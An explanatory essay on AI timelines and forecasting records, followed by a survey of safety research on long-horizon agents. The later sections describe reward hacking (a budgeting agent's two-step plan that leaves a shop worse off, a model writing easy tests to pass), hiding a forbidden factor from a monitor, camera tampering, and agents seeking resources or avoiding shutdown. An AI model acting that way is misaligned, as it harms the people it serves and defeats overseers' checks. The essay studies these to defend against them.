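The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, and some members would probably give earlier dates now. But the timing can explain only part of the twenty-year gap. Most of it already existed in April, when the AI Futures Project's forecasts were only a year or two later than its November forecasts.

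Experts on the same panel also disagree, even when they answer the same questions about the same milestones. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore still leave about half the uncertainty. The great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

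People with short timelines tend to expect that automated research will speed up further research and that skill at research will carry over to most other mental work. People with long timelines doubt at least one of these claims. Neither group has much direct evidence about whether research skill carries over, which is the more important question for planning.

People on both sides are also overconfident. *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* reports that Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. One question asked what percentage of human competitors the best AI would beat in a programming contest. A range of 0 to 100 was certain to be right, but respondents gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever the result. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

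### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts about 2025 were fairly good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions with results on several benchmarks and finds that most predictions were close, though forecasters greatly underestimated progress in hacking. Forecasts for 2026 and beyond have done much worse. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

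| Who forecast | What they forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey respondents | OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Survey respondents | Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey respondents | SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
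| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Most forecasters | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| Superforecasters | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd says superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd also says the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that things they said would happen within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

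Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and they probably apply to others as well. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how AI systems' scores rise. An improvement that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%.

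The experts' worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study had given a 60% chance of this happening by 2040, even though AI "substantially assisting" a human would have counted. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and Marcus dismissed his July 2025 prediction as "pure fantasy".

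AI researchers' forecasts haven't always been this far off. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, and concludes that on the whole they got the pace about right. When the article was written, AI had begun to write high-school essays but still couldn't fold laundry. Researchers can evidently be right on average about many narrow tasks and still be 28 years off on an important one.

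Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he only briefly mentions some questions on which forecasters who expected little from AI did better. Most people predicted that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by now, and he agrees that it hasn't. Because this prediction was about real-world effects rather than benchmark scores, it is real-world evidence in favour of the slower forecasts.

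### Scoring the shortest timelines

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because it contains many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared them with what happened and found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. With data up to July 2026, the figure was about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario showed twelve months ahead takes about eighteen months.

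They worked out what this would mean for the scenario's most important prediction, that AI will go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. At 75%, without that allowance, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028.

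The overall grade combines very different results. Programming scores rose much more slowly than the scenario predicted, reaching 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 instead of 85%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew almost exactly on schedule according to one version of the forecast and a third slower according to another, because the forecast's original graph contained an error. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, they got 75% for 2025 instead of 65%, though they consider this a worse measure. They graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result.

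Todd thinks this makes *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts, and adds that it showed what its authors considered the single most likely course of events. Their median dates were later, because events can fall much further behind the most likely date than ahead of it. We should therefore expect a scenario written this way to run somewhat ahead of reality.

The AI Futures Model, which the group built after *AI 2027*, missed in the opposite direction. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group inferred in November from METR's estimate. One such unlikely result doesn't discredit a model. If the true overall speed-up at Anthropic were at the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times instead of 1.7, and there would be little error to explain.

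If the 1.7 figure is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but progress on most of the scenario's other measures is behind. The group's forecasts therefore haven't been consistently too early or too late, so readers can't correct them by moving every date in the same direction.

Cotra's record is similar. In January she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. Less than two months later she judged this much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four reliably. She raised her guess to over 100 hours.

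By November leading models had reached about 40 hours, which was at the top of her January range but less than half of her March guess. Even if that figure doubled every 3.6 months, it would take nearly five months to reach 100 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then, but she may have overcorrected. If so, her March guess was too high by more than a factor of two, a larger error than in the January forecast it replaced, which was too low by less than a factor of two.

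### From benchmarks to a broad ability

A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores well understands how fast AI is improving at things researchers can measure. This accuracy deserves some weight, since someone who expected 32% on a test that AI had nearly mastered may also be expecting too little elsewhere. But the misses of 2025 and 2026 are weaker evidence than a dozen independent errors would be, because most of them follow from the same mistaken judgement that the faster trend might not last.

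Forecasters who predict benchmark progress more accurately don't seem to give earlier dates for broad abilities. AI experts predicted recent progress better than superforecasters did, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel the experts' date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The three-year difference is too small to mean much on its own. Still, if underestimating benchmark progress were the main reason for late dates, the superforecasters should have given the later one.

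A benchmark can be a good early sign that AI will produce new ideas, as it was in mathematics. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but AI reached 94% on FrontierMath and solved a Millennium problem in the same month. However, an AI system can check a proof as it works. Nobody has found an equivalent of FrontierMath for planning in business or politics, and the nearest tests, such as simulated shops and judgement tasks, are too few or too new to have a record of forecasts.

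Even with a perfect forecast of time horizons, we wouldn't know how long a horizon is enough. Cotra suggests that if teams of agents could divide any long project into short pieces, doing 80-hour tasks consistently might be enough. But she thinks that dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task. Two months is about 330 working hours, or two doublings beyond 80 hours. For such a project, agents that had reached 80 hours would need another seven months at the fastest recent doubling time, or fourteen at the slower one. Cotra is also writing about software, where a team can often find out within days whether the pieces fit.

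## What could bring the date forward or push it back?

AI companies use AI for a growing share of their own research. If this speeds up research, better systems arrive sooner and speed it up further, and long-range planning could come much earlier than it would at a steady rate of progress. But the date could slip because long plans give developers very few results to train on, agents learn little from their own experience, and computing power is expensive. Governments or companies might also choose to slow AI development.

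### AI that does AI research

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to write the code and run an experiment to see whether it helps. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to a researcher at Anthropic, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI's help, they now try far more ideas.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial of one part of this process. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial compared two models, so it doesn't show how fast anyone would have been without AI, and a script's running time is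 very easy to check. Still, things have changed since early 2025, when METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster they would have to be to double it. Suppose computing power and better methods each contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with computing power still contributing one, means that methods must contribute three. Cotra also assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

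rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same chips, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. On the same assumptions, doubling the pace again would take more than five times the current labour, even if ideas got no harder to find.

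In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12x in October, close to Cotra's figure, but METR gave the answers little weight. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and calculates only that coding agents make researchers more than twice as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

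The best evidence that this feedback has begun is METR's November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

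METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the team supported the overall estimate of a twofold speed-up. That estimate covers only well-specified tasks and rests partly on evidence METR couldn't publish.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

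METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. This guess matters more for dates than the 1.9 figure does, because if AI is causing the extra speed, better AI should increase it further, whereas hiring or a single good idea might not. One of the researchers METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

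Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for the 80%, because Anthropic redacted them. Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this conclusion on trust. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

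In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the report added that a speedup of more than two times seemed plausible, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the figure was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

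### Other explanations for the same data

Anthropic's scores jumped in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos may simply be larger than its predecessors, in which case progress could slow again once computing power returns to its trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. He argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out because they keep rising at the faster pace.

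A jump and a faster pace can both be real. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a new slope, which reduces the lasting acceleration without removing it:

| Way of analysing the scores | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| METR's alternative assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
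| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 times |
| Jump at Mythos, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times |

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests instead that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models didn't speed up like this until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then.

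This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and METR thinks AI wasn't the only cause at that point. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later. The pace should stay level or fall if reinforcement learning is the reason, but keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate. That would favour METR's explanation, but the scores are too uncertain to confirm such a small change.

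OpenAI's experience is evidence against a large effect from AI on the pace of research. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that the company's researchers have used far more AI since July, while the number of experiments each one runs has almost levelled off. If AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, we would expect a clear effect at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good. The number may have levelled off because experiments are waiting for chips. Researchers might also be choosing better experiments, which a count wouldn't show.

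Later in November, METR examined an acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was probably catching up, applying two years of ordinary research at once after failing to scale up this stage for two years. If so, OpenAI can't repeat this kind of catch-up every year.

Automated research very likely moves the date forward, but by an uncertain amount. Forecasters can easily count its effect twice, because the 3.6-month doubling time that METR's November results imply already includes most of whatever speed-up AI had produced by then. Only further acceleration would make the date earlier than that trend implies. If the pace of progress doubled every year, horizons would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 in about 13 months instead of 20.

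How much AI speeds up progress on long-range planning also depends on what researchers know how to train. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. Running experiments faster will help researchers close those gaps only if they have a good way to tell better judgement from worse.

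### Why long plans are hard to train on

Reinforcement learning depends on scoring many attempts at a task and making the choices in the best ones more likely. Newsroom America notes that scoring is harder when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

The number of complete trials falls quickly as the wait for a result gets longer:

| Time from first action to result | Trials in a year, one after another |
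|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 52,560 |
| 1 day | 365 |
| 1 month | 12 |
| 1 year | 1 |

If each trial lasts a year, ten rounds of improvement would take ten years, however fast AI research became. A developer could have a thousand agents manage a thousand shops at once, but all the results would come from the same year, with the same weather and economy, and no agent could have used one result to do better at the next attempt.

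Yearly results also contain little information. A shop might make several decisions a day but get only one profit figure a year, which doesn't show which decisions helped. Chance also makes the effect of a decision harder to detect. Suppose a better pricing policy adds £50 to a shop's yearly profit, while chance moves that profit up or down by about £500 (one standard deviation). To detect the £50 with reasonable confidence, meaning at twice the standard error, a developer has to compare about 800 shops using the new policy with 800 using the old one for a year each, a total of 1,600 years of shop operation.

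This bottleneck delays planning relative to coding. The arithmetic is solid, but it implies a long delay only if agents have to learn planning from complete real-world trials. They might avoid that in at least four ways.

**Simulation** is the most direct, because a computer can run a simulated year of trade in far less than a year. The agent therefore gets many trials, but it learns how the simulator's customers behave. If they return after a price cut more readily than real customers do, the agent will learn to cut prices too far, and more practice will reinforce the mistake. To build a good simulator, developers need the same causal knowledge they want the agent to have. They have it for a board game or a warehouse, but much less of it for next year's market.

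With **decomposition**, developers divide the plan into parts that produce results sooner. The shop could count returning customers in the first fortnight of December rather than wait for the annual accounts, so the agent would get several trials a year instead of one. This works if returning customers lead to profit. If the discounts attract only bargain hunters, the agent will get better at attracting people who cost the shop money.

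Developers can also train **a model to judge plans** based on the opinions of experienced people. It can score a plan in seconds, but its scores measure how good the plan looks to people who haven't seen the result. Even quick, objective checks miss many problems. METR's *Notes* include a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed automated tests. An agent trained against an imperfect judge also tends to find the judge's weaknesses, so its plans may become more persuasive without becoming better.

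**Transfer** from short tasks to long ones would make the shortage of trials matter much less. An agent that has learned from short tasks to check its assumptions, keep track of what depends on what and abandon a failing approach might do the same on a year-long task, helped by the advice about planning in its training text. Todd expects this, and agents' rising success at freelance projects is some evidence for it.

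Progress has sped up in some areas but not others, which is a reason for caution. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared several possible trends on four measures of ability. On the three that lean towards programming and mathematics, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast as older models. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

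A computer can score WeirdML's answers too, so difficulty in checking them can't explain the difference. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning can fail to carry over even to another kind of programming test, which makes them less likely to carry over to decisions about prices or strategy. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it may have missed a modest acceleration.

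### Memory and learning on the job

People usually get better at running a shop over a year, but an AI agent may not. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay the same until the developer supplies a new version. Anything the agent learns about the shop's town while working there must be in its notes or its context window.

Notes work well for facts such as a supplier's terms. They work less well for skills, and an agent can use a note only if it realises the note is relevant. The models in Epoch AI's board-game test hardly improved with practice, and the agents that Wang, Bai and colleagues studied often forgot their rules on long runs.

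Developers could instead update the weights as an agent works, which researchers call continual learning. But new training can damage what a model already knows, and it might learn a false lesson from one lucky December. A safer method is to collect experience from many agents and use it to train the next version. If 10,000 shops shared their records, a developer would have 10,000 year-long trials after one year, enough to settle several questions like the one about pricing. But shop owners might not want to share their records with a company that also serves their competitors.

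Weak memory delays reliable long-range planning, since a planner that can't learn from a failed plan is likely to repeat it. Solving this would bring the date forward more than most other single advances, because every working agent would become a source of training data. It is also one of the hardest advances to forecast. Past trends can't show when researchers will find a new method, and better note-taking might be enough without one.

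### Computing power and money

Shortages of chips, electricity and money all slow the growth of computing power. If computing power stopped growing but methods kept improving as before, effective compute would grow fivefold a year instead of thirteenfold, based on the growth rates in Kwa's simpler model. On a logarithmic scale, this is about 63% of the old pace. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need chips for the experiments that improve their methods.

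In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that extra research labour can speed up AI progress even if computing power doesn't grow faster. AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without faster growth in computing power, which he thinks refutes a strong version of some economists' view that progress would hardly speed up under those conditions. He finds it more plausible that a shortage of chips will start to matter later, when AI does most of the research and there are too few chips to test its ideas. Even then, he expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times as fast.

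Reinforcement learning may face a more immediate limit. A company can expand it cheaply while it takes only a small share of training compute. A tenfold increase raises the total bill by less than half if reinforcement learning starts at 5% of the total, but makes the bill five and a half times as large if it starts at 50%. dprkay thinks the share is now very high and might be impossible to double again. On this argument, the fast progress since 2024 came from a cheap expansion that can happen only once, and horizons will go back to doubling about every seven months.

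If the slowdown began immediately, a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours on METR's tests would arrive in early 2030 instead of mid-2028. If the fast pace lasted another year first, it would arrive around spring 2029. The timing is very uncertain because METR's results up to November show no sign of a slowdown, and companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power.

So far, money has mostly brought the date forward. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* More revenue pays for more chips. But such growth can't continue for long, and a company that borrowed heavily expecting eightfold growth could be in trouble if it gets threefold.

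Automated research is also expensive. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's charts that AI use by a researcher at the company's 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day at what are probably customer prices. If the real cost is a tenth of that, each such researcher's use costs almost $190,000 over 250 working days. Three more doublings would raise that to $1.5 million, more than most companies would pay unless the AI were doing a large part of the job. Cheaper models would postpone the problem.

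### A deliberate slowdown

Because the November dates from Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, a reader who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect later dates even if everything else in their forecast is right. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if development continues freely and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and sees a 30% chance of a serious slowdown. The overall probability is then

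0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

We have no good record for estimating the 30%. In September, as Brinsa notes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, while his company was improving its models faster than before. Companies have a reason to wait for their competitors to slow down first. A frightening accident or an agreement between governments could change this quickly, and neither could be predicted from trends in benchmark scores.

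The length of the delay depends on what stops. If all work on AI halted for a year, every later date would move back by about a year. If only the supply of chips stopped growing for a year, while methods improved as before, the delay would be about four and a half months on Kwa's figures. A ban on large training runs might cause an even shorter delay, because companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods, then train a much bigger model as soon as the ban ended. A slowdown long enough for investors and researchers to leave the field would cause a delay longer than the slowdown itself.

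A pause of this kind could delay planning less than coding. Agents already in use would keep running shops and managing projects, and after a year developers would know how the agents' decisions over that year had turned out.

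## What research is preparing for AI systems that plan far ahead?

An agent that can predict what its actions will cause can also find harmful steps that help it reach its goal. If those steps come months apart, each may look ordinary at the time, and people may not understand their purpose until the last one. Some harmful steps, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, would help with almost any goal.

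Researchers are trying to limit how far ahead training rewards reach, separate prediction from action, check plans against an explicit model of the world, and infer an agent's plans from its behaviour or internal activity. They have tried short-range rewards on a commercial language model and looked for plans inside several open models. Systems that only make predictions and plans that are checked mathematically are still mostly proposals.

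### An agent with a yearly budget

Suppose the shop owner wants an agent to manage the shop's money. A developer trains it on many simulated years and rewards it according to the shop's bank balance on 31 December. In March, the agent switches to a supplier that allows 60 days to pay. In mid-November, it orders 500 extra units at £6 each and sells them all before Christmas at £5 each. This raises the 31 December balance by £2,500, but a £3,000 bill falls due in January, leaving the shop £500 worse off.

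The plan needs both steps. If the shop had to pay on delivery, the November order would have lowered the December balance by £500. But in March the owner has no reason to object to a supplier with generous terms. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

### Limiting how far ahead rewards reach

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the extra £2,500 in December encourages every action that led to it, including the change of suppliers in March. Training favours the action a in situation s with the highest value of

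r(s, a) + expected later rewards,

where r is the immediate reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose replacing the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be, made without seeing the results. The agent can still learn long plans, but training encourages only steps that make sense to the overseer. In the example, the owner might approve of the new supplier but would give a low rating to an order for goods that the shop can sell only at a loss. The agent then has no incentive to learn the plan, even if the owner never realises that the two steps are connected.

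Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, the model's measured reward was lower but its programs were better. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

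In another setting, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.

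The last setting was a small grid world in which an agent could earn extra reward by interfering with a camera. The further ahead the agent was trained to seek reward, the more likely it was to interfere. But when the overseer's judgement was poor, the agent had to be trained to look somewhat further ahead to do the task well. A developer with an imperfect overseer may therefore have to accept some of the risk that MONA is meant to remove.

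The overseer can't solve this by looking at how plans turn out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden use of nationality returned. *MONA three month later* adds that a person giving approval shouldn't rely on a highly accurate simulator either, because the agent could then learn to produce outcomes that people rate highly even though they don't understand how the agent got them.

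The main objection to MONA is that it may prevent an agent from learning good plans that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. On a smaller scale, a shop owner who didn't believe that a price cut in November would bring customers back in December would disapprove of it, and the agent would not learn to make it.

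MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. If the developer rewards the agent for each day's revenue, selling goods below cost earns an immediate reward, and only strong disapproval from the owner would outweigh it. The agent still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the grid world's perfect overseer with one that had learned to judge actions from examples. The best resulting agent never interfered with the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath thinks the agent needed more training, which seems likely because it had 1,536 training steps and the original agents had about a million. The result therefore shows little about how good an overseer has to be.

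Farquhar and colleagues see MONA as preparation for agents whose strategies people can't follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. Developers already do something similar to MONA when they train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies, but they move away from it when they reward agents for the results of long tasks. MONA also has a practical advantage for year-long plans, because an overseer can judge each step immediately and the developer doesn't have to wait a year for the result.

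### Separating prediction from action

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, would rather build a system that predicts the world without trying to change it. He and his colleagues proposed this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), partly as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues in detail that such a system would be safe.

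The design starts with the training data. If a supplier writes "our prices are the lowest in the county", the system records that the supplier wrote this and treats its truth as a separate question. It then estimates the probability of each possible explanation for the statement. The system is meant to learn to explain what people say, including by what they want, instead of imitating them.

Training also rewards the system only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, not for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this condition consequence invariance. It is stricter than MONA, which still allows rewards for immediate results. The predictor can forecast what would happen if somebody acted on its answer, but training doesn't reward it for one outcome over another.

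When the predictor serves as a guardrail, separate code compares the odds of harm with and without an action. Suppose the predictor gives the shop a 90% chance of being worse off at the end of January if the agent places the November order, and a 10% chance otherwise. Placing the order raises the odds of harm from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. A guardrail with a tenfold limit would block it. The prediction has to be about an intervention, because shops that place large orders in November are usually doing well, and that correlation could make the order look safer than it is.

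The guardrail helps only if someone has specified the right harm. If it checks only whether the shop will be overdrawn on 31 December, it will let the order through, even though the prediction behind that decision isn't deceptive.

Bengio and colleagues also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their main result is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

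To define R, Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. As an invented example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because nothing in training rewards those errors. Both expectations rest on arguments rather than measurements, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test them.

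The result depends on several other assumptions. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the training data must achieve, but they don't yet have a complete algorithm for doing so. Their argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. One wrong estimate of Christmas sales could cost the shop £500 without any coordination, and the theorem offers the owner little protection against that.

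A more basic objection is that an honest predictor can become part of a planner. Suppose the owner lists a thousand budgets, asks the predictor how much each would leave in the bank on 31 December, and chooses the highest. That search could find the same harmful plan as the agent, even though every prediction was honest and the predictor had no goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't cover agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now researching such agents, and claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but if a guardrail blocks a good plan, the owner loses the plan's benefits.

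LawZero has mostly published arguments so far, along with some experiments on existing models. One experiment, listed in LawZero's *Research*, found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The researchers discuss whether this ability might help a model notice that it is in training.

Money is no longer the obvious constraint. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Scientist AI is still a proposal, but Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

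### Checking plans against a world model

David Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger evidence of safety than good test results. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they describe adding three parts to an AI system. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable results, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

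For the budget, the world model could be a ledger with the bank balance and the due date of every bill. The specification could require the shop to pay each bill on time until the end of next March. Suppose the shop would otherwise have £400 in the bank when the £3,000 bill falls due. The extra sales would raise this to £2,900, so the verifier would reject the November order, even without knowing why the agent wanted to place it. If the shop had £600 instead of £400, it could pay the bill. The plan would then pass even though the shop would lose £500, because the specification covers late payments but not losses.

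That check needs only arithmetic because the example states how many units the shop sells, which a real owner doesn't know in November. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using, where feasible, a cautious model that allows for at least every relevant effect that could really occur. If the model includes the possibility that nobody buys the extra stock, the verifier will reject any extra order on credit for more than £400, including very profitable ones. To let good orders through, somebody has to decide how badly sales could realistically go, and the guarantee is no more reliable than that judgement.

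This is the main difficulty with the approach. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the model only needs to describe the parts of the world that matter for the specification. Engineers may be able to write those down for a piece of software or a machine, but they lack the causal knowledge to do so for next year's market, as do developers who try to simulate it.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, supports this work through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. ARIA first planned to develop specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools. It dropped that plan in November 2025 because general AI systems were improving so quickly, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The agency decided that better tools for the next generation of AI would achieve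 more.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* says £18 million intended for training AI systems went to the tools instead. It adds that timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper", a system that would check an AI's actions before allowing them, had become less likely. ARIA also cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for safe AI.

The programme now concentrates on tools and cybersecurity, and Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as its director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the aim as using many AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the physical systems they control. Several of the theoretical projects have closed, but others continue, including one at Oxford on formally certifying AI agents.

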